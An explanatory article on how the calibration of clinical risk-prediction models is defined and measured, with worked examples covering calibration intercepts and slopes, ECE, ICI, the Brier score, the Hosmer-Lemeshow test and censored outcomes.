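# Calibration as a safety check for clinical risk-prediction models, and whether input representation changes it

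## What does it mean for a clinical risk model to be calibrated?

A clinical risk model, or clinical prediction model, is a formula or algorithm that uses data about a patient to estimate the probability of a medical event. The event may already be present, such as a malignant ovarian tumour, or lie in the future, such as death within 30 days. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to treat, test or watch more closely, and to help patients make choices about their care. A model is calibrated when its predicted risks agree with how often the event happens. For example, about 12 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 12% should have the event. Checking calibration is one of the basic safety checks on a risk model. Models can now take the same patient's data as a few measurements, a long sequence of codes or written text, which raises the question of whether calibration depends on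 the form of the input.

### Two models and the decisions they inform

The American Heart Association's 2023 PREVENT equations are a regression score, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The inputs are age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, a measure of kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the person takes blood pressure drugs or statins. Women and men have separate equations. The equations give the probability of cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, over the next 10 years. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, calculated that a hypothetical woman with average values for everything but age has a risk of 0.3% at 30 and 17.4% at 79. Her risk passes 7.5%, the level at which the 2025 American blood pressure guideline recommends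 starting medication, at about 68, and the equivalent man's risk passes it at 63. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, explain that a version of the equations that leaves out heart failure guides statin prescribing.

Regression scores for yes-or-no events usually do their adding on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 12% has odds of 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, here about −1.99. A risk of 50% sits at zero, and the scale has no upper or lower end, so whatever the inputs add up to, the sum converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. In logistic regression, the standard method, the sum is

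L = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where the x's are the patient's values, the b's are the coefficients and a is a constant (the intercept). The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Adding a fixed amount to L multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and adding 0.69 doubles them.

Other models draw on the electronic health record and are too complex to calculate by hand. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one for patients on ordinary hospital wards. The model has 97 inputs, including vital signs and their recent trends, laboratory results, age, the time of day and nurses' records of how much oxygen the patient is getting. It uses gradient-boosted trees, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it. Whenever a new observation enters the record, the software recalculates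 the probability that the patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

Staff see that probability rescaled to a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. In past records, 9.0% of readings at 93 or above came before a deterioration. A nurse who took a score of 93 for a 93% risk would be wrong by a factor of about ten, and the error would come from misreading the score, not from the underlying probabilities. It therefore matters whether a calibration check uses the score or the probability. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, describes how staff act on a similar alert in its hospitals. Software scans the records every hour, and if a patient's score for the next 12 hours is above a threshold, specially trained nurses review the case and may contact a rapid response team on the patient's unit.

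### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers report a risk model's discrimination far more often than its calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the share of all possible pairs of one patient with the event and one without in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

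The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives risks of 2%, 10% and 40% to three groups of patients. Doubling the odds of every prediction changes these risks to about 4%, 18% and 57%. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does not change, but only 10 of every 100 patients with a stated risk of 18% will have the event. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

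Real models show milder versions of this. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, its AUROC was 0.91, which is very good. Yet 434 of the women had malignant tumours, 23% more than the sum of the predicted risks. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) cite a comparison of two heart-risk models in 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. A version of the older Framingham model predicted risks that were too high, but its AUROC was 0.776, so anyone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked it.

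### Four levels of calibration

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four levels of agreement between predicted and observed risk, some much more demanding than others. Most of the later medical literature uses these levels.

Mean calibration, also called calibration-in-the-large, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the share of patients who have the event (the event rate). ADNEX did not meet this requirement in the 894 women.

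Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread. Predictions with too much spread are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones, so a model can be right on average but wrong at both ends. The check uses two numbers, an intercept and a slope on the log-odds scale. A logistic regression fitted in the standard way automatically passes on the data used to build it, so that result is no evidence that it will pass on new data.

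People usually call a model calibrated when it is moderately calibrated, meaning that among patients with the same predicted risk, the event happens at that rate. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes this condition as P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r for every r, where Y = 1 denotes the event and S is the predicted risk. A weakly calibrated model can fail to meet this condition. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, then fitted a model that used the raw marker instead. The calibration intercept and slope were perfect, but a flexible curve of observed against predicted risk deviated from the diagonal.

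Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of predictor values. For example, a model might predict a 20% risk for each of 200 patients, half of whom smoke. If 30 smokers and 10 non-smokers have the event, the overall rate is 20%, so moderate calibration holds. If smoking is one of the model's inputs, strong calibration fails, because smokers and non-smokers have the same predicted risk but event rates of 30% and 10%. If smoking is not an input, this difference does not violate strong calibration, because calibration is always relative to the predictors the model uses.

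No one can verify strong calibration in practice, because there are too many combinations of predictor values and too few patients with each. The simulations in the hierarchy paper used just four predictors with three possible values apiece, which makes 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained a single person, whose observed event rate can only be 0% or 100%, so even a correct prediction of 30% would not match it. When the team developed a model on 10,000 simulated patients and tested it on another 10,000, the observed rates for the combinations still did not match the predictions. They matched only when the team used 10 million patients for development and 10 million for testing. The problem is worse for real models, because inputs like age and blood pressure are continuous and nearly every patient's combination is unique. Researchers can still learn something by comparing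 predicted and observed risk within subgroups, such as women over 60 with diabetes, but narrower subgroups are less informative. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian and recommend aiming for moderate calibration.

However, a model can be moderately calibrated without distinguishing between patients at all. In the ADNEX test, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. A model that gave every woman a risk of 49% would have had the right average, and 49% of the women with that predicted risk would have had cancer. It would even count as strongly calibrated, because a model with no predictors has only one combination of predictor values to get right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and it would not help a surgeon decide which women need the bigger operation. A useful model has to give different patients different risks, and there is more than one calibrated way to do that.

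### Why calibrated models disagree about one patient

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) shows that equally calibrated methods can put the same patient in different risk groups. In its example, three of six patients will have the event. A method sorts the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this, all with identical calibration and discrimination, and no patient is in the same group in all nine. A patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group in six of them and in the low-risk group in the other three.

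Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1866. Any person belongs to indefinitely many groups (women, women of 50, women of 50 with kidney disease), and each group has its own event rate. A predicted risk is the rate in the group of people who share the patient's values on the model's inputs, so changing the inputs changes the group and the risk. The probabilist Richard von Mises thought it was "total nonsense" to call any one value an individual's risk. Stern advises stating what the number is conditional on, such as "10-year risk of heart attack given the Framingham risk factors" rather than "10-year risk of heart attack".

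The PREVENT equations have an optional input, the amount of albumin in the urine. For a 50-year-old woman with stage 3 kidney disease, no diabetes and otherwise average values, Krishnan and colleagues calculate a 10-year risk of 3.9% if her albumin is near normal and 6.8% if it is severely raised. A doctor who has not ordered the test uses the base equations and gets the same number in both cases. That number can be perfectly calibrated as an average over women whose albumin has not been measured.

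A model that is well calibrated across a whole population can be poorly calibrated among people with high urinary albumin. In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) calculated a calibration slope, which measures how observed risk rose with predicted risk across tenths of the population. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher slope means more events than predicted. The log-odds slope used to assess weak calibration has the same name but is a different measure. The median slope for the base equations was 1.03 in women and 0.94 in men. Among people with marked albumin in the urine it was 1.39, and adding albumin to the equations lowered it to 1.05.

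Disagreements between established models can be much larger. Stern recounts a study by Stanley Lemeshow and colleagues, who applied two models that predict death in intensive care to the same 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their average predictions differed by one percentage point. But an individual patient's two predicted risks differed by 10 to 20 points in 19.1% of cases, and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and shared only three.

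Models can give the same patient very different risks even when they use the same inputs. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer on the same six predictors and applied them to the same 100 patients. They varied the algorithm, the way of measuring the tumour, the handling of missing values and the hospital that supplied the training data. The middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned 4 percentage points on average when only the random sample of 10,000 training patients changed, and 39 points when the other choices varied too. More data hardly narrowed the wider span. Average discrimination and calibration were about the same in both exercises, but an average over so many models can hide some poorly calibrated ones, which may account for part of the spread. Cancer was also common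 in these patients (37%), which leaves more room for predictions to differ than a rare event would.

People draw different conclusions from this. Lemeshow's team held that intensive care models should not decide the care of individual patients, and Stern largely agrees. Barreñada and colleagues think a model is worth using if treating patients according to it does more good than harm across a population, even though an equally good model would have picked out some different people. They do want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss the estimated risk with a patient. Their position seems right for setting policy, but it doesn't support telling a patient that 12% is her risk in any deeper sense.

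### Development and validation

Calibration also depends on which patients researchers check it in. They estimate a model's coefficients or grow its trees from development data, which always contain some chance patterns. A model that is too flexible for the amount of data will fit these patterns along with the real ones. This is overfitting, and it typically makes predicted risks too extreme in new patients. In simulations by Van Calster and colleagues, a model of exactly the right form, developed on only 100 patients, had a calibration slope of 0.80 in 10,000 new patients, and its AUROC fell from 0.694 to 0.668. With 10,000 patients for development, the slope was 1.00.

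Internal validation checks for overfitting by testing the model on patients from the same population, such as a held-back group. It is a weak test of mean calibration, because the average prediction will match the event rate in the population that supplied the data. Testing mean calibration requires external validation, in which the finished model is tested on patients from another place, time or database. Churpek and colleagues developed their ward model in seven Illinois hospitals and tested it in 21 hospitals in four other states, first on past records and then on 205,946 new admissions as they came in. The PREVENT team tested its equations on 21 further data sets with 3.3 million people. As noted above, the median slope for women was close to ideal, but slopes in the middle half of the data sets ranged from 0.81 to 1.16, so the same equations predicted too much risk in some populations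 and too little in others.

It can be hard to guess in advance whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for blocked coronary arteries developed with data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the condition. In Innsbruck, Austria, the model overestimated risk and its predictions were too extreme, although one would expect it to underestimate risk there because 44% of patients had the condition.

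## How is calibration measured?

Every measure of calibration compares predicted risks with what happened to a set of patients. In a made-up example, a model gives 600 patients a risk of 5%, 300 patients a risk of 20% and 100 patients a risk of 60%. Multiplying the number of patients in each group by their risk and adding the results gives 150 expected events, but 121 patients have the event.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed risk |
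|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 36 | 6% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 45 | 15% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 121 | 12.1% |

The predicted risk is slightly too low for the 600 patients at the bottom and far too high for the 100 at the top. This is seldom so easy to see with a real model, because nearly every patient has a different predicted risk, so there are no ready-made groups in which to count events.

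### The observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration intercept

Calibration-in-the-large depends only on the totals. The observed-to-expected ratio, or O:E ratio, is

O:E = Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted risk of patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if that patient has the event and 0 if not. The ideal value is 1. A lower value means that the model overestimates risk on average, and a higher value that it underestimates. Here the ratio is 121/150, or about 0.81. In the ADNEX test described above it was 1.23.

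Opposite errors cancel out in this ratio. If the event had occurred in 65 of the 600 low-risk patients instead of 36, the ratio would be exactly 1, even though the real risk in that group would be almost 11% rather than the predicted 5%.

The calibration intercept also measures calibration-in-the-large, but on the log-odds scale. With L again standing for a patient's predicted log-odds, the analyst fits

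log-odds of the event = a + L

and a is the constant that, added to everyone's log-odds, makes the expected number of events equal the observed number. The ideal is 0, and a negative value means that predicted risks are too high on average. In the example a is −0.31, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.73 and turns the three risks into 3.7%, 15.5% and 52.3%. The total is now 121, as it should be. But the low-risk group, for whom 5% was already too low, is further off than before.

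Most people will find the ratio easier to interpret than the intercept. ADNEX had a calibration intercept of 0.81, so the predicted odds of cancer would have to be multiplied by about 2.2 for the predicted number of cancers to match the actual number. This would raise the predicted number by only 23%, because multiplying the odds has little effect on risks that are already high. A risk of 95%, for example, would rise to about 98%.

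### The calibration slope

To find out whether the predictions have the right spread, the analyst lets the regression multiply L as well:

log-odds of the event = a + bL

The coefficient b is the calibration slope, a check that goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1958. Its ideal value is 1. In the example b is about 0.70, so the predicted risks are too extreme. If the model puts one patient's odds at ten times another's, the real ratio is about five (10 to the power 0.70). The fitted line turns the three predictions into 5.9%, 15.6% and 39.2%, close to the observed 6%, 15% and 40%. For the coronary artery model that overestimated risk in Innsbruck, Van Calster and colleagues report a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, both worse than in the example.

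The regression that yields the slope also yields a constant, here −0.72, which some papers also call the calibration intercept. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (2026), which describes a score for the people of Ontario, takes an intercept and a slope from a single regression of this kind. But −0.72 is the fitted log-odds for a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, whose real risk would be about 33%. Reading it as average overestimation would make the problem seem more than twice as large as it is on the log-odds scale, where the correct figure is −0.31.

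Even together, the intercept and slope describe only a straight line. Suppose the three groups had 45, 32 and 73 events instead, so that the observed risks were 7.5%, 10.7% and 73%. The total would be 150, as predicted, and the calibration intercept and slope would be 0.00 and 1.00. But patients with a predicted risk of 20% would have about half that risk. The low-risk and high-risk groups would have more events than predicted and the middle group would have fewer, a pattern that a straight line cannot show.

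### Calibration curves

A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, shows such a bend. It plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis, so perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. In the simplest version, the analyst sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into five or ten groups of equal size, and plots each group's event rate against its average prediction. The running example gives three points, the first just above the diagonal and the other two below it.

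Group boundaries are arbitrary, and patients with quite different risks can fall in the same group, so many analysts prefer a smoothed curve. The usual method, loess, estimates the event rate at each predicted risk from patients with similar predictions, giving the closest ones the most weight. An alternative is logistic regression with splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. ADNEX's smoothed curve was above the diagonal almost everywhere, so the model underestimated risk for both low-risk and high-risk women.

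Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, point out two problems with calibration curves. First, a curve looks equally important across the whole range of predictions, even where it is based on only a few patients. A histogram of the predictions along the bottom of the plot helps, as do confidence bands. Second, it is hard to judge by eye which of two curves is closer to the diagonal. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing several models, and it is the main reason for summarising a curve in a single number.

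### Expected calibration error and the integrated calibration index

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups, weighted by their size:

ECE = Σ (n_g/N) × |p_g − o_g|

Here n_g is the number of patients in group g, N is the total, p_g is the group's average predicted risk and o_g its observed risk. The ideal is 0. In the example,

ECE = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.041

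so predictions are off by 4.1 percentage points on average.

The integrated calibration index (ICI) does the same with a smoothed curve in place of groups:

ICI = (1/N) Σ |pᵢ − ôᵢ|

where ôᵢ is the height of the curve at patient i's predicted risk. If the curve passes through the three observed risks, the ICI is also 0.041. If the analyst uses the straight line from the slope regression instead, it is 0.039. Austin and Steyerberg add two relatives, E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of the gaps. An older measure, Emax, is the largest gap. In the example E50 is only 0.01, because most patients are in the low-risk group, and Emax is 0.20.

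The choice of summary measure can reverse a comparison between models. Austin and Steyerberg trained four models on 9,298 Canadian heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days, and tested them on 6,932 later patients. A logistic regression with splines had an ICI of 0.013. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an ICI of 0.027, about twice as large. But the largest gap, Emax, was 0.227 for the regression and 0.066 for the forest. The regression's worst errors were among the highest predictions, where there were few patients. I would trust the ICI over Emax here, since the confidence intervals for Emax were too wide to separate any of the four models. Emax was also sensitive to the smoothing method. For a plain logistic regression, it fell from 0.238 to 0.158 when Austin and Steyerberg switched to another version of the same method, while the ICI barely changed.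 But if a decision concerns only very high-risk patients, an average over all patients is the wrong measure, and Austin and Steyerberg suggest calculating the ICI within the relevant range of predicted risk.

ECE depends on how patients are grouped. In the running example, putting the 5% and 20% patients into one group of 900 gives an average prediction of 10% and an observed risk of 9%. The underestimate for one set of patients offsets the overestimate for the other, and ECE falls from 0.041 to 0.029 without any change in the predictions. The ICI depends on the smoother, though usually less than ECE depends on the grouping. Studies do not always distinguish the two measures clearly. The Ontario team found smoothing too slow to compute, so it used 100 groups and called the result equivalent to an ICI, although by the definitions here it is an ECE.

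Neither measure shows the direction of the error, and both are in absolute percentage points, which can make models of rare events seem better calibrated than they are. If 1% of patients have an event and a model gives every patient a 2% risk, it predicts twice the actual risk, but its ECE is only 0.01. For the same reason, an ICI tends to grow as follow-up lengthens and events accumulate. *Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (2026) tested a model that predicts the return of breast cancer. Among women who had not had drug treatment before surgery, the ICI for recurrence in or near the breast was 0.0005 in the first year and 0.0030 in the fifth. A reader needs the event rate to judge whether these values are small. Austin and Steyerberg reject a universal cut-off for an acceptable ICI.

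### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A patient with a predicted risk of 60% adds 0.16 to the sum if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. A score of 0 requires predicting 100% for everyone who later has the event and 0% for everyone else. The running example scores 0.1009.

People often take a lower Brier score to mean better calibration. *Early Precise Prediction and Severe Risk Stratification of Intrahepatic Cholestasis of Pregnancy* (2026), a review of models for a liver disorder, puts it that way. This is a mistake, because the score also reflects how well the model separates patients and how uncertain the outcome was to begin with. As *A-calibration* (2025) notes in discussing tests for survival models, a decomposition named after Allan Murphy makes this explicit. When everyone in a group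 has the same predicted risk,

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_g/N) × (p_g − o_g)²

resolution = Σ (n_g/N) × (o_g − ō)²

uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

where ō is the event rate among all patients. Reliability is the calibration part. It resembles ECE with the gaps squared, and despite the name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed risks differ from the overall event rate, so it rewards a model for sorting patients into groups that really differ. Uncertainty has nothing to do with the model.

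The table compares three sets of predictions for the same 1,000 patients: the original ones, corrected ones that match the observed risks of 6%, 15% and 40%, and a prediction of 12.1% for everybody.

| Predictions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (5%, 20%, 60%) | 0.0048 | 0.0103 | 0.1064 | 0.1009 |
| Corrected (6%, 15%, 40%) | 0 | 0.0103 | 0.1064 | 0.0961 |
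| 12.1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.1064 | 0.1064 |

The original model has a better Brier score than the constant prediction (0.1009 against 0.1064), although only the constant prediction is calibrated, because the model's better resolution outweighs its worse reliability. Only the top two rows have the same groups, so only the difference between their Brier scores comes entirely from calibration.

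Uncertainty makes up most of the score in all three rows, so comparing Brier scores across populations can mislead. Predicting the event rate for everyone scores 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.0099 when 1% do. A score of 0.05 would therefore be very good in the first population and very poor in the second. The scaled Brier score partly corrects for this by dividing the model's score by that of the constant prediction and subtracting the result from 1. It is about 0.05 for the original model, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant prediction. The scaled score still mixes calibration with discrimination. When a model gives every patient a different risk, the analyst also has to group patients before splitting the Brier score, so the three parts depend on the grouping and no longer add up exactly to the total.

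### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test asks whether the gaps between expected and observed events are larger than chance would produce in a calibrated model. The statistic is

H = Σ (O_g − E_g)² / (n_g × p_g × (1 − p_g))

with O_g and E_g the observed and expected events in each group, usually tenths of the patients by predicted risk. The ideal is a small H. In the example the three groups contribute 1.3, 4.7 and 16.7, for a total of 22.6. In new patients, a calibrated model would give a value this high about once in 20,000 tests (p ≈ 0.00005, from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom).

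The test detects the problem here, but its result depends heavily on the number of patients. With a tenth as many patients and the same predicted and observed risks, H would be 2.26 and p would be 0.52, so the test would miss the problem even though a prediction of 60% would still mean a real risk of 40%. If a million patients had a predicted risk of 10.0% and 10.1% of them had the event, the test would reject the model (p < 0.001) over a medically unimportant difference. In the heart attack study, it rejected all four models, including the regression whose average error was 1.3 percentage points.

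A large p-value is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, but researchers still treat it as proof. *Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure* (2026) reports p-values of 0.68 in the patients used to build the model and 0.52 in a second group, and concludes that the test supports good calibration in both. The second value is the same as the one for the miscalibrated model above. The paper also reports a calibration intercept of 0.000 and a slope of 1.000 in both groups. Those values are automatic in the development data, as noted earlier, but matching them to three decimals in new patients is very unlikely to happen by chance. It seems more likely that someone refitted or adjusted the model to the second group before measuring calibration, in which case the figures don't show how well the original predictions performed.

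### Events that take time

All these formulas assume that every patient's outcome is known. When the outcome is an event within five years, it is often unknown for some patients because they join the study late, move away or stop attending. Their outcomes are censored, meaning the records show that the event had not happened by a certain date, but not whether it happened later.

Ignoring censoring can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. McLernon, Giardiello and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Performance and Clinical Usefulness in Prediction Models With Survival Outcomes*, tested a model of breast cancer recurrence or death on 686 German women. Within five years, 285 had the event and another 280 were censored. Dividing 285 by 686 treats all 280 censored women as if they had no event within five years. It gives a risk of 42%, against an average prediction of 50%, so the model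 seems to overestimate. The Kaplan-Meier method instead calculates the risk among the women still under observation each time an event occurs, and combines these risks over the five years. It gives a five-year risk of 51%, which makes the O:E ratio 1.02.

To draw a calibration curve, the analyst can apply the Kaplan-Meier method within groups of patients with similar predictions. Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*, prefer a smoothed curve. They take the predicted risk by a chosen time, fit a flexible survival model with that prediction as its only input, and use the model to estimate each patient's real risk. The ICI is then the average gap between the predicted and estimated risks, as before. *calibmsm* (2025), which presents software for models with several possible outcomes, describes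 another approach that drops censored patients and gives more weight to similar patients who remained under observation. Such methods assume that patients who disappear from the records face the same risk as comparable patients who stay, which is hard to check. If sicker patients are more likely to drop out, the "observed" risk is too low.

A survival model can also be well calibrated at one year and poorly calibrated at five, so each time that matters to a decision needs its own curve. Another option is to compare the number of events observed with the number predicted over each patient's follow-up. In the German data, the ratio of the two was also 1.02. Deaths from other causes need to be handled differently from loss to follow-up, because a woman who dies of a stroke cannot have a later recurrence.

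### What the STRATOS group recommends

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, is guidance from the STRATOS initiative, an international group that advises researchers on analysing observational studies. It assesses 32 measures and recommends that every study of a medical risk model report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit (which weighs true positives against false positives), and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event.

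The group judged each measure on two criteria. First, it should be proper, meaning that in the long run no other set of predictions can score better than the true risks. Second, it should clearly measure either statistical performance or the quality of decisions. A measure of decisions must give different weights to errors that are not equally bad, such as a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation. Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who have the event with the share of events that the model flags, met neither.

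The mean absolute prediction error, which is the average distance between predicted risk and outcome, is an improper measure because it can score a wrong prediction better than the correct one. In a group whose real risk is 20%, predicting 20% for everyone gives an average error of 0.32, while predicting 0%, which wrongly implies that everyone is safe, gives an average error of 0.20.

Classification accuracy, the share of patients on the right side of a decision threshold, has a similar defect. In the 2024 preprint of the guidance, Van Calster and colleagues used a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating on a benign tumour too aggressively. When they adjusted ADNEX's predictions, which had been too low, to fit the outcomes, calibration improved by every measure but accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. More women now had predicted risks above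 10%, so the model flagged more of the cancers but also many more benign tumours. Accuracy fell because it counts both kinds of error equally. Net benefit barely changed.

The preprint advises against 11 measures. These include the mean absolute prediction error, accuracy, F1, the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and the area under the precision-recall curve, which many researchers prefer to the AUROC when events are rare. Van Calster and colleagues object that the precision-recall curve leaves out patients whom the model correctly classifies as low-risk, and that the area under it depends on the event rate. They accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures if a paper reports both.

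All the calibration measures the group reviewed passed, including ECE and the ICI, but the group considers none of the numbers essential. The O:E ratio, intercept and slope each give a partial picture, and ECE and the ICI do not show the direction or nature of the errors. The group calls the plot "by far the most insightful approach", especially when smoothed. For internal validation, it accepts the slope alone, mainly as a sign of overfitting. It discourages the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. Steyerberg co-wrote both this guidance and the paper proposing the ICI. The two are compatible because a plot is best for understanding what is wrong with one model, while a number is useful for ranking several models on the same patients.

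The preprint appears to misclassify ECE and the ICI as strictly proper, a term for measures on which only the true risks achieve the best expected score. In the running example, predicting 12.1% for everyone gives an ECE of 0, however much the patients' risks differ. The preprint's supporting simulation could not have shown this, because none of the ten incorrect sets of predictions it compared with the true risks gave everyone the same risk.

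Machine-learning papers often give ECE as their only calibration result, so readers cannot tell whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk. Suppose the three groups in the example had 24, 75 and 80 events, for observed risks of 4%, 25% and 80%. ECE would still be 0.041, but the O:E ratio would be 1.19 instead of 0.81 and the slope 1.36 instead of 0.70. The patients at highest risk would then have a higher risk than predicted instead of a lower one.

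Many of these papers also calculate ECE from the model's confidence in the outcome it rates as more likely, not from the predicted risk of the event. Patients with predicted risks of 20% and 80% then fall into the same group, because the model has 80% confidence in "no event" for one and in "event" for the other. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and their real risks are 15% and 75%. The model overestimates everyone's risk by five percentage points, but the outcome it rates as more likely is correct for 85% of the first set and 75% of the second. The ECE is zero because these average 80%, the same as the model's confidence.

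## How far can a reported calibration figure be trusted?

Calibration measures are estimates from a limited number of patients, so chance can make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is. With ECE, chance also pushes the figure upwards. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, and the prediction is right. On average 20 of them will have the event, but one sample might contain 15 events and another 26. ECE counts both as gaps, so they do not cancel out. For a correct prediction p in a group of n patients, the average gap is about

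0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

or 0.032 in this case. If every group looked like this one, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.032. With 10,000 patients in each group, it would be about 0.003. This makes it hard to compare ECE values from data sets of different sizes, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out.

Chance gaps also make differences between models look smaller. Suppose the patients' real risk is still 20%, but a second model predicts 23% for them. Its true ECE is 0.03, and the first model's is 0. In groups of 100 patients, the second model's measured ECE will average about 0.040 and the first model's about 0.032, so a true difference of 0.03 shows up as about 0.008.

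### The number and type of groups

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They built a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions resembled those of an image classifier, drew a million samples of 200 cases, and sorted the cases in each sample into 15 groups, or bins. The measured error was consistently well above zero, and the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

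ECE can also be too low when opposite errors within a group cancel out, as in the merged group of the earlier example. Using more groups reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer patients in each, which makes the gaps due to chance larger. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of groups grows with the number of cases. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived a best number mathematically. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of groups grows more slowly than the number of cases. The best number also depends on the true calibration curve, which is unknown in practice.

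Machine learning researchers usually calculate expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting predictions into 15 groups of equal width, which suits clinical models badly. The first group covers predicted risks from 0 to 6.7%, and for a rare event nearly every patient may fall into it. Suppose half the patients have a predicted risk of 1%, the other half 5%, and everyone's real risk is 3%. The average prediction in the group matches its event rate, so the ECE is zero, although every prediction is wrong by two percentage points. Groups with equal numbers of patients would separate the two halves and give an ECE of 0.02.

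Roelofs and colleagues also found less bias with groups of equal size. They recommend either of two corrected versions of ECE. The first subtracts an estimate of the gaps that arise by chance, and the second uses as many groups as it can while observed risk still rises from each group to the next. For each of ten image classifiers, they compared three recalibration methods. The standard 15-group ECE identified the best method for three classifiers, and the second corrected version did so for seven.

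*V-ECE* (2026) compares some of the many other versions of ECE, including smoothed estimates and estimates that fit the calibration curve on one part of the data and apply it to another. Readers cannot interpret "an ECE of 0.02" unless the paper also reports which version it used and the number of patients.

### Smoothed curves

Chance affects smoothed calibration curves too, especially at the ends of the range, where there may be very few patients.

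Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how unstable a calibration curve can be. They took a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, and simulated outcomes using the model's own predictions as the true risks, so the true curve was the diagonal. They drew 100 curves, each from 100 patients with about 43 events. The curves ranged from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%, and from about 0% to 30% for predictions below 5%. Anyone who saw just one of these curves could easily have concluded that the model was badly wrong for low-risk patients.

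The ICI is the average distance from such a curve, so it is biased upward too. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated a perfectly calibrated model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The average ICI was 0.020 in studies with about 100 events and 0.014 in studies with about 200. An ICI of 0.02 from a study with 100 events is therefore no evidence that such a model is miscalibrated.

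### How many events a validation study needs

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large data set. It recommended using at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, which became a common rule of thumb.

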